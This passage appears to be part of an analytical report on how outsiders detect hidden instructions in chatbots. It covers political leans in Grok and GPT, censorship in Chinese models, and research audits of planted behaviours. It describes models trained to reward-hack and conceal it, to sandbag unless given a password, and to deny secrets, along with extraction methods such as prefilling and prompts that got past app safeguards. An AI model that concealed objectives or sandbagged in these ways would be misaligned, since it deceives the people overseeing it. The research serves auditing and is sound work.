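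The most obvious possible cause is the system prompt, which the app adds and a plain API request may lack. Wang and colleagues tested this for five of the models by adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' prompts. The models' consistency across repeated runs fell almost to the level of the apps, but the average gap in accuracy, ignoring direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the apps may have used different versions of the models. Whatever the reason, pasting a published prompt into an API does not reliably recreate the public chatbot, and the Times's recreations of Grok may have had the same weakness.

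Testers also can't assume that the API always makes a model look better or always makes it look worse. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and in the app it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation describes both API models used in the study as ways to evaluate ChatGPT's behavior.

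Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model completely reversed its behavior between tests two months apart. If someone runs the first condition in March and the second in May, an update may therefore explain any difference between them. Alternating between the conditions on the same day is safer.

Different political answers from an app and an API are only weak evidence of a hidden political rule in the app, because the two also differ on arithmetic and reading questions that no company has a reason to slant. A tester should first measure the gap on these neutral questions and then check whether the gap on political questions is larger.

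### Forced choices in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US congressional and governors' races. It told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races.

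The models often picked candidates who were unlikely to win. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's report on the study, says GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

Still, a forced choice can make a slight preference look extreme. A model that leans only slightly toward the Democrat in every race will name the Democrat almost every time. The 97% therefore shows that GPT's preference was consistent, but not that it was strong.

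OpenAI objected that Convovo had used an API and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", while the ChatGPT app declined to answer the same question. Grok's app also declined. Parikh replied that simple prompts later got past the apps' safeguards and produced recommendations that largely matched his earlier results.

OpenAI's objection is a good one if the issue is how often ChatGPT tells people how to vote. It almost never did in Princeton CITP's test, which used ordinary accounts in the last days before the election. But a refusal in the app doesn't show that the underlying model has no preference. After the vote, ChatGPT began recommending candidates, mostly Democrats. This only suggests a preference, because users had named priorities such as the cost of childcare, and a Democrat's platform may have matched them more closely.

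At TechCrunch's request, Parikh also ran 30 races with web search turned off. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one and neither in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights", while Grok's depended on the terms it searched for and the sources it found.

The change in Grok is far too large to be chance, so its Republican choices almost certainly depended on search in some way. There are several ways this could have happened:

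- Grok may have chosen search terms that favored Republicans. It tended to look up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT more often looked up healthcare and abortion.
- The search tool may have ranked conservative pages highly. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%.
- Hidden text may have told Grok where to look or what to trust.

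A tester could isolate the effect of the sources by turning search off and pasting the pages that GPT found into Grok's prompt, then pasting Grok's pages into GPT's. If Grok started choosing Democrats, the pages would be the main cause of the difference.

Parikh's conclusion about GPT goes slightly too far. The 24 choices show that GPT favored Democrats even without search, but they don't rule out a hidden prompt, because OpenAI can add its own system prompt to API requests, as it did with GPT-5. When the researchers removed search, they also supplied the candidates' names, so two things changed at once. Grok declined so often that its three Democratic choices reveal very little about its preferences without search, since three coin tosses would all favor the Democrat one time in eight.

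Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that Convovo had not written and could not see or remove. Bot Mutiny doesn't describe how the researchers counted these tokens. But developers pay by the token, so an API normally reports how many input tokens it processed, and anyone can subtract the length of their own message from that number.

Parikh called the additional input potentially "hidden instructions", and according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), this was no longer a simple bug in the settings. The token count establishes that xAI's system added something, but not that the text was political. A model needs a description of its search tool before it can use it, and 1,240 tokens, very roughly 900 words, would be a plausible length for one, though it is also more than enough for a rule about elections.

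The same count could help decide between these explanations. A tester could send "hello" with search on and again with it off. If turning search off removed the additional tokens, they would probably be tool instructions, though such instructions can include rules about which sources to prefer. If the tokens remained, the tester could try to extract them and check whether the recited text was about the right length, since a recitation of 200 tokens would clearly be incomplete.

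One of Convovo's findings is evidence against a rule to support every Republican. Parikh said that Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment. The finding is still consistent with an instruction to favor conservative positions or sources, or with no instruction at all.

### Why a political lean is not enough

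Many chatbots lean the same way politically without any sign that their developers told them to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) simulated votes in the 2024 US presidential election with 18 models and found that the models preferred the Democratic nominee. The preference was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, than in the base versions. Training can therefore strengthen a political lean, whether or not the developer intended it to.

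Ordinary readers also notice the lean. Researchers at Stanford's business school put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning.

Search can also give a model's answers a political lean. During Japan's election of February 2026, researchers gave five models the policy positions of invented voters and asked which party to support. For voters with left-leaning positions, all five recommended the Japanese Communist Party. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to the sources the models could access. OpenAI, Google and xAI are unlikely to have all told their models to favor that party.

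A question's framing can matter as much as its topic. Fortune (2025) reported that MIT researchers collected more than 16 million answers from a dozen models during the 2024 US campaign. They asked the models 12,000 questions almost daily, and MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* explains that they varied the framing and added statements such as "I am a Republican". Comparing answers across such variations can show whether an apparent lean comes from the model or from the way a question was asked.

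In Barmettler (2026), 66 models came out left of center on abstract political questionnaires but tended towards the center and the status quo on actual Swiss referendums. A model from the French company Mistral approved 17% of the proposals when asked in German and 82% when asked in Romansh. Grok and Mistral voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whatever their political direction. Testing Grok only on left-wing proposals would therefore have shown a strong conservative bias, while testing it only on right-wing ones would have shown the opposite.

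The scoring method can add its own political bias. If an AI judge scores mildly left-wing answers as neutral, it will rate a truly neutral chatbot as slightly right-wing. A constant error like this largely cancels out when a tester compares two conditions, because it affects both scores, but not when the tester reports a single chatbot's position on a political scale. The change in Grok's answers between two prompts is therefore better evidence than any rating of how conservative Grok is.

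GPT's preference for Democrats is therefore about what one would expect with no instruction, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Grok's preference for Republicans is more unusual and suggests that something specific to xAI's product caused it. That could be a written rule, but it could also be Grok's training, its search tool or its easy access to posts on X, which appeared in 41% of its answers.

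A narrower pattern, such as a preference for candidates Musk supports, would be more revealing. A tester could describe pairs of fictional Republican candidates with the same record and policies, say that Musk had donated to one and another billionaire to the other, then swap the donors and ask again. A general preference for Republicans would not explain why Grok favored Musk's candidate. If Grok did so consistently, and other chatbots given the same descriptions did not, the cause would have to be something about Musk in particular that Grok had learned or that xAI had put in its instructions.

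## Finding what Chinese models will not say

Testers can also look for hidden instructions by listing the subjects a chatbot avoids, since a refusal is easier to recognize than a political lean. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with Chinese models. China's government requires AI companies to restrict political content, and several of those companies let anyone download their models' weights, so outsiders can run a model without the company's app or servers.

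If a model gives no useful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it may lack the information. It may also refuse anything that sounds dangerous, as most chatbots do when someone asks how to make a bomb. Or its developer may have deliberately made it suppress the subject. A model that lacks the information should fail however people ask. If the cause is a general tendency to refuse, other companies' models should refuse the same questions, and this one should refuse similar questions about other countries. Suppression should leave signs that the model has the information, such as facts that appear in an occasional answer but are usually missing.

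### Ruling out general caution

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with American models to check whether R1's refusals reflect general caution. It calls a refusal "global censorship" if the other models refuse too, and "local censorship" if only R1 does. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects. Many of those prompts asked for something harmful and merely involved China, so R1's refusals of them are poor evidence of a political rule.

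They therefore built their own collection, starting with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, a news organization that saves censored material. They derived 96 categories from these articles, then gathered matching questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They threw out every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the rest only if R1 censored them. This left 10,030 questions. R1 refused 2.7% of these and gave a stock answer favorable to China to the other 97.3%. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with a paragraph asserting that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times.

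Naseh and colleagues kept only the questions that R1 censored, 10,030 in all, so that number does not measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories. Its lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, mostly ones about Tiananmen, so two companies under the same government had evidently released very different models. But that count doesn't include any answers that evaded the question by reciting the official position, as R1 usually did. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) shows Alibaba's later Qwen3-Next evading questions this way, and notes that software searching for stock refusal phrases would miss it.

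### What DeepSeek left out of its answers

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used R1's visible reasoning to look for suppression. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, each linked to at least one article the authorities had censored. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each topic as a "social issue in China". They then checked which words from the topic appeared in the reasoning and which in the answer.

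Twelve topics got no answer. The API blocked four of them with an error message about risky content and returned a blank for the other eight. For another 72 topics, about 11% of the total, the reasoning contained key terms from the question but the answer contained none. R1 had evidently identified the subject before changing it. This doesn't quite prove that R1 had the facts, because a model can repeat the words of a question without having any information about the subject.

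For comparison, Qiu and colleagues chose 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the blockage of the Suez Canal and internet censorship in Iran. R1 answered all 20, with no blank responses, blocked responses or complete changes of subject. But the researchers dropped the words "in China" from these questions, so the two sets differed in country as well as sensitivity. A model that tended to avoid every question about Chinese society would have produced the same contrast.

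Twenty harmless topics is also a very small sample. R1 blocked or evaded 84 of the 646 sensitive topics, or 13%. If it had blocked or evaded harmless topics at the same rate, it would still have had about a 6% chance of answering all 20.

Part of the main set makes up for this. Its questions on 37 topics in technology, science, the environment and rural life did contain the words "in China", and R1 didn't block or completely evade any of them. So those words alone were not enough to make R1 change the subject. A better baseline would have used harmless Chinese topics, such as high-speed rail, along with politically sensitive topics from other countries.

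The 13% is far below the near-total censorship reported in *R1dacted*. The gap probably has more to do with how each team counted censorship than with which models they tested. An answer that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China would pass the keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan", and answers of this kind made up nearly all the censorship that Naseh and colleagues found. The questions also differed, since one team asked for comments on topics in the news and the other asked pointed questions. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to different models, saying that the high rate in *R1dacted* came from smaller models derived from R1. But that rate was for R1 itself, and Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3% of the smaller models' answers.

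Qiu and colleagues also tried to work out what R1 would have said without suppression. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's real answers used words such as "government", "transparency" and "oversight" less often than V3's replies did, and more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*.

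This is weaker evidence than the 72 evasions. V3 is a different model and was responding to a page of reasoning instead of a short question, which could easily change its vocabulary. "Innovation" is also common outside propaganda, and "objective", "core" and "dimension", which were also missing, are more typical of essay feedback than of forbidden politics.

### Refusals by language and country

If a company restricts its chatbot only for a domestic audience, refusals should depend on the language of the question. The company might instead protect certain people and subjects in every language. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared these patterns across countries by asking 14 models from China, Russia, the United States, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations.

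The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese, but they refused more questions about people born in China than about people born anywhere else. These two models' refusals seem to have depended more on whom the question was about than on the language used.

Google's Gemini showed a similar domestic pattern. With its default safety filters on, it refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A chatbot's reluctance to discuss politicians from its own country is therefore not enough to show that a government ordered it. Noels and colleagues say that outsiders often can't tell whether a restriction is intentional.

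Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model did not mention an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In their test on accusations and opposition to serious crimes, only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had any point that met this threshold, so the evidence about Wenxiaoyan is limited. Most of the models were also Western, so a non-Western model that described people differently would appear to be withholding information.

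Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. These three rates are comparable with each other, but not with the 100% for English, because the researchers selected the questions using R1's English answers. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that the later version R1-0528 also followed the state's position more closely in Chinese than in other languages. A tester who uses only English may therefore underestimate what Chinese users encounter.

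### Searching for topics nobody listed

These audits all began with people or subjects that the researchers had chosen, so they could easily miss a rule that nobody expected. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote a program that builds its own list. It works like a web crawler, which finds new pages by following links from the pages it already has, and it repeats three steps:

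1. **Generate candidates.** The program begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and gets the model to list related terms by supplying the opening of its reply. It keeps the first ten.
2. **Remove duplicates.** It translates Chinese terms into English, compares terms by meaning, much as Zheng and colleagues compared recitations, and drops any that are too close to one it already has. The researchers set the cutoff using 154 pairs of terms that they had labeled by hand.
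3. **Test for refusal.** The model writes six requests about each remaining term and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half the time, the program records the term as refused.

The program then picks a refused term at random and starts again from there. At the end, another language model groups the terms into topics.

The third step protects against confabulation, because the crawler counts a topic only if the model then refuses requests about it.

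Rager and colleagues checked the method on Tulu-3, a model whose developers published the data they used to train its refusals. The data cover 36 topics. The abstract says the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the text gives a rate of 0.83, which would be 30, and the results for each category also add up to 30. Asking Tulu-3 to list its forbidden topics found 28, two fewer than the crawler's 30, and took fewer prompts.

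This check shows that the crawler can find most of the topics in a known list, but not how many of the refused topics it reports were never on such a list. Tulu-3's refusals are also mostly ordinary ones, such as declining to help with fraud, and its developers had no reason to make it conceal them.

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on examples written by R1. It found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, protests, censorship and the Chinese political system. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics had not revealed these. Neither Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 nor the original Llama model refused the same subjects. Llama's answers suggest that the refusals came from DeepSeek's additional training rather than from the text Meta had used.

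Naseh and colleagues got a very different result from what appears to be the same model, which censored only about 15 of their 10,030 questions (0.15%). One possible reason is that the crawler has the model write the requests, and one about "subversive content" may be for help with something illegal, whereas Naseh and colleagues had removed questions that other models had flagged as unsafe. The crawler also records a topic as refused even if the model declines only three of six requests. Running the 10,030 questions with the crawler's exact software and settings would help explain the difference. For now, the crawler's list is better evidence of which subjects can cause a refusal than of how often they do.

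The list is also not a copy of anyone's instructions, because a model can learn to refuse topics that nobody chose. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it also censored other sensitive Chinese subjects that the added examples had not covered. DeepSeek may not have meant R1-70B to refuse anything political, since a few of R1's censored answers in the training data could have caused the refusals. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their crawler can't distinguish deliberate training from this kind of accident.

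### The app, the API and the downloaded weights

To find the source of a restriction, a tester can put the same questions to the public app, the developer API and a downloaded copy of the model. The downloaded copy runs without the company's system prompt, search tool or filters. If it still refuses, the cause is in the weights. If it answers and the app doesn't, the company has probably added the restriction outside the model.

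R1 censored political questions even as a downloaded model, so at least part of its behavior was trained in. Two other results also point to training rather than a keyword filter. The censorship largely survived translation into Korean and Farsi, which a simple list of Chinese and English keywords would not explain. And when Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarize or translate the censored articles, they saw no censorship, although a keyword filter would have matched the same names and events there. R1 seems to have learned to censor its answers to direct questions about these subjects.

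The downloaded QwQ-32B model refused almost nothing. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's web chatbot was much stricter with the same model, so most of the restriction came from the service.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) located such restrictions more precisely. In March 2025 they asked the chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Alibaba 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They repeated every test five times and recorded the data sent between their browser and each company's servers. This data contained more than the screen displayed.

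Researchers found blocking at three points. Some services rejected the question itself. Some let the model write an answer and then withdrew it, sometimes after nearly all the text had reached the user's computer. Some retrieved search results that the browser never displayed. An answer withdrawn after the server has sent it points to an output filter, as do ChatGPT's broken-off answers about David Mayer.

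Across the five repeats, blocking was very consistent for questions but not for answers. This is expected, because a question filter checks the same text every time, while an answer filter checks text that can vary between repeats. A tester without access to the data traffic can use this difference as a clue to which filter caused a block.

The wording of a refusal is a less reliable clue. Noels and colleagues assumed that a refusal repeated word for word across many questions came from separate software, because a model's own refusals should vary. But the downloaded version of R1 also gives a stock refusal, in which it apologizes and calls itself an assistant designed to be helpful and harmless, so training can evidently produce word-for-word repetition too.

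A downloaded copy can also behave differently from the version a company runs. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove its political censorship, released the result as R1-1776, and found no censorship left in its own tests. When Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version, it answered normally at full precision, but a compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits to save memory, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that its API had been serving a compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Compression, rather than an added rule, had restored behavior that Perplexity thought it had removed, so testers need to examine the version that the public uses.

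### Models that know what they usually deny

A correct answer is the best evidence that a model is not ignorant of a subject it avoids. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (March 2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues looked for such answers in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They had the larger model, Qwen3-32B, attempt each question five times, then selected the 100 questions it answered least accurately and kept 90 of those for the main test.

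To judge the answers, the researchers compiled a list of over 1,500 facts. They generated 20 answers to each question with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, split these answers into separate statements, and kept the statements that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. For a question about symbols people use to remember Tiananmen, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks.

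When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually replied that the government protects them, but occasionally it described restrictions on language and religion. A model might get a yes-or-no question right by chance, but it is very unlikely to get a series of specific details right that way, so it must have learned them.

Asking a model once is therefore a poor way to test whether it knows a fact. If a model gives a fact it knows in only 5% of its answers, asking ten times has a 40% chance of revealing it, and asking 50 times has a 92% chance.

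Casademunt and colleagues also tried techniques for drawing out information the models had learned, such as filling the conversation with unrelated material or giving the model further training in honesty on other subjects. Over ten answers per question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts before the honesty training and 73% after it. The training material didn't mention the censored subjects, so the model can't have learned the extra facts from it. Naseh and colleagues also got full answers from R1 to 97.9% of the questions it had censored.

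Qwen3 could also recognize many of its own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed it its own answers as though another model had written them, it judged their accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. It should not have been able to do this if it believed the official account.

The researchers chose the 90 questions because Qwen3 tends to answer them falsely, so the questions do not show how often it gives false answers in general. The researchers also favored questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused. They used American models as the standard of truth, and those models could share an error or a bias, though this matters less for a concrete detail like a statue than for an interpretation.

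Casademunt and colleagues repeated part of the test on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three initially scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness, but the same kinds of techniques raised their scores considerably. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B are the newest models in any of these audits, so the results may not apply to models that Chinese companies released later in 2026.

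### Could censored training data be the cause?

Chinese models may also avoid subjects because of the text they learned from. Decades of censorship have removed much discussion of protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet, while official accounts remain. A model trained on that text could have gaps in its knowledge or repeat the government's positions even if its developer gave it no instructions about those subjects.

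Training text seems to have some effect on models made outside China. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* on Chinese state-media material in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use to train language models. The article stresses that the paper doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese, the mainland script, but not in traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Western company is unlikely to have written a rule for only one script, so the training text is the better explanation.

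In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu tested whether training text could explain the whole difference between Chinese and other models. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, before DeepSeek's R1 existed, so they can't have picked them to make R1 look bad.

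They reasoned that if Chinese training text were the cause, a model should refuse much less often in English. The models refused somewhat less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. So training text may contribute but probably isn't the main cause. The test isn't decisive, because a model can apply what it learned in one language to another.

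In another test, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive topics, including some that the Chinese government allows people to discuss publicly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics. Pan and Xu take this as evidence against several other explanations, including technical weakness and differences in training data. It is good evidence against technical weakness, which should affect all topics, but weaker evidence against censored training data, because the subjects missing from the Chinese internet are the sensitive ones.

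One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate ignorance from suppression. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, a Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu count such inventions as a sign of censorship because they keep the truth from the user. Noels and colleagues exclude them because a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. The second view seems more plausible for this answer, since a company that wanted to hide Liu would have little reason to invent a career for him, whereas a model trained on almost no text about him might well invent one.

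Training text is a poor explanation for most of the other findings. Gaps in the text should leave a model without the information, but R1 and Qwen3 had learned much of what they withheld. An abundance of official statements could make a model repeat them even if its training text also contained the truth, which might account for some of Qwen3's false answers. But it would not teach a model to apologize and refuse, since newspaper articles don't contain such replies. Nor would it explain why R1 usually skipped its reasoning on these questions, or why filters withdraw an answer after the model has written it.

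### China's rules for chatbots

China's published rules give outsiders reason to expect such restrictions before testing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. As Pan and Xu summarize them, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Article 21 penalizes violations under existing laws.

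The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that two AI services had to shut down in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had registered by November 2025. During a campaign between April and July 2025, the regulator announced that companies including 360 had improved their systems for "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". Testing the chatbots could not have provided this account of companies installing filters, which comes from the regulator itself.

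Chinese law affects how much an audit can prove. Suppose a pattern of refusals is five times as probable if a company has a hidden political rule as if it doesn't. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance of such a rule should now put it at about 36%. Someone who started at 90%, because the law demands such restrictions, should now be about 98% sure. The same refusals therefore justify much more confidence in a hidden rule at a Chinese company than at a company under no such law. When Grok began praising Musk, no known law gave auditors a similar reason to expect a hidden instruction.

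The subjects that Chinese models most often avoid, such as Taiwan's independence, Xinjiang and protests, are close to what Article 4 prohibits. In Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, and it was the only one based on a version released before the Measures took effect. But this is one model from one company, and companies differ in many other ways. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that the regulations caused the refusals.

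The law also complicates the argument about training data, because it requires companies to use lawful data. In the 2025 campaign, the regulator said that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources. If a company removes text about Tiananmen to satisfy the regulator, its model may truly lack that information, but the omission is still deliberate.

The Measures are public but don't list the questions a chatbot must refuse. Each company has to turn broad phrases such as "harming the nation's image" into training examples, blocked terms and filters, and users don't see those choices. R1's stock refusal doesn't mention the law. The differences between R1 and QwQ-32B suggest that companies make these choices very differently, and a cautious company may block more than any official asked for. An audit can show that R1 avoids a subject and that the weights are partly responsible, but not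 whether the regulator demanded that particular refusal or DeepSeek chose it to be safe.

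## How often outside testing misses a concealed rule

The researchers who tested Chinese models could use the law and censored articles to choose which subjects to try. Nobody had a similar list for Grok, and people found its misinformation line and its fixation on South Africa because the answers looked odd. The public cases include only hidden instructions that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many have gone unnoticed.

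Experiments can partly show how often outside testing misses a concealed rule. Researchers plant a behavior in a model, give the model to testers who don't know what the behavior is, and count how often the testers miss it.

### Audits of planted behaviors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

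That is a good result, but it comes from four teams and one model. AI agents did much worse on the same problem. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their agent solved it 13% of the time, even with tools for examining the model's internals. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

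Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviors. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

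When the agent could only chat with the model and set its system prompt, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. It reliably found behaviors that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely found a rule that made the model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. In one group of models, it identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, because the bias appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation.

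Grok's digressions about South Africa were conspicuous. We can't reliably use the 35.5% to estimate how many hidden rules are still undiscovered (it would give almost two for every one found), because researchers chose these 14 behaviors to test auditing tools, and nobody knows whether companies' real hidden rules are more or less conspicuous. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, so a stronger investigator would probably find more. On the other hand, an outsider who publicly accuses a company can't make ten guesses and count only the best one.

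### What internal access adds

Results are mixed on whether testers with access to a model's internals do much better than outsiders. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarizes work by Marks and colleagues, who found that asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, could recover the objective.

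In *AuditBench*, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

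The most successful tools were black-box, with rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. A second AI model wrote many varied inputs for them, and the agent read the results. But these tools did things an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. One wrote the beginning of the model's reply and had the model continue it, which researchers call prefilling. Another had the model write the user's next message. That tool exposed the rule about Anthropic researchers in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

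In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also got their best results from prefilling. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. The secret was a particular word, the user's gender, or an encoded instruction in the prompt. Prefilling revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time but mostly failed to reveal the word. Examining the models' internals helped less.

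These success rates are encouraging, especially for the encoded instruction, which is the closest of the three to a hidden line in a system prompt. But Cywiński and colleagues told the auditing model what kind of secret to look for. It had only two genders to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time, and it got five guesses at the instruction. An outsider who suspects that a chatbot has a hidden rule but doesn't know what it concerns faces a much harder problem.

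The hardest models in *AuditBench* are a better guide to that situation. The agent found their behaviors 22.2% of the time, averaged across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their models most resemble the future systems developers will need to audit.

A clean result from a test like this is weak evidence that a model has no hidden rule. Suppose a test detects hidden rules 35.5% of the time and never gives a false positive. A clean result is then about 1.55 times (1/0.645) as likely if there is no rule as if there is one. Someone who thought a hidden rule was 50% likely before the test should still think it about 39% likely after a clean result. At the 22.2% detection rate, that figure would be about 44%.

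### False accusations

Testers sometimes report hidden behaviors in models that have none. *AuditBench* can't show how often this happens, because every model in it had a planted behavior and the agent's task was to name it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included both innocent models and models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. One team, which the UK's AI Security Institute helped to run, prepared two models that did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three that performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

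The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues attribute these errors to the team's heavy reliance on transcripts and prompting, where harmless quirks looked suspicious. ChatGPT's goblins could have misled an outside tester in the same way.

The team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But this training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the experiment shows that experts with far more access than the public can do worse than chance.

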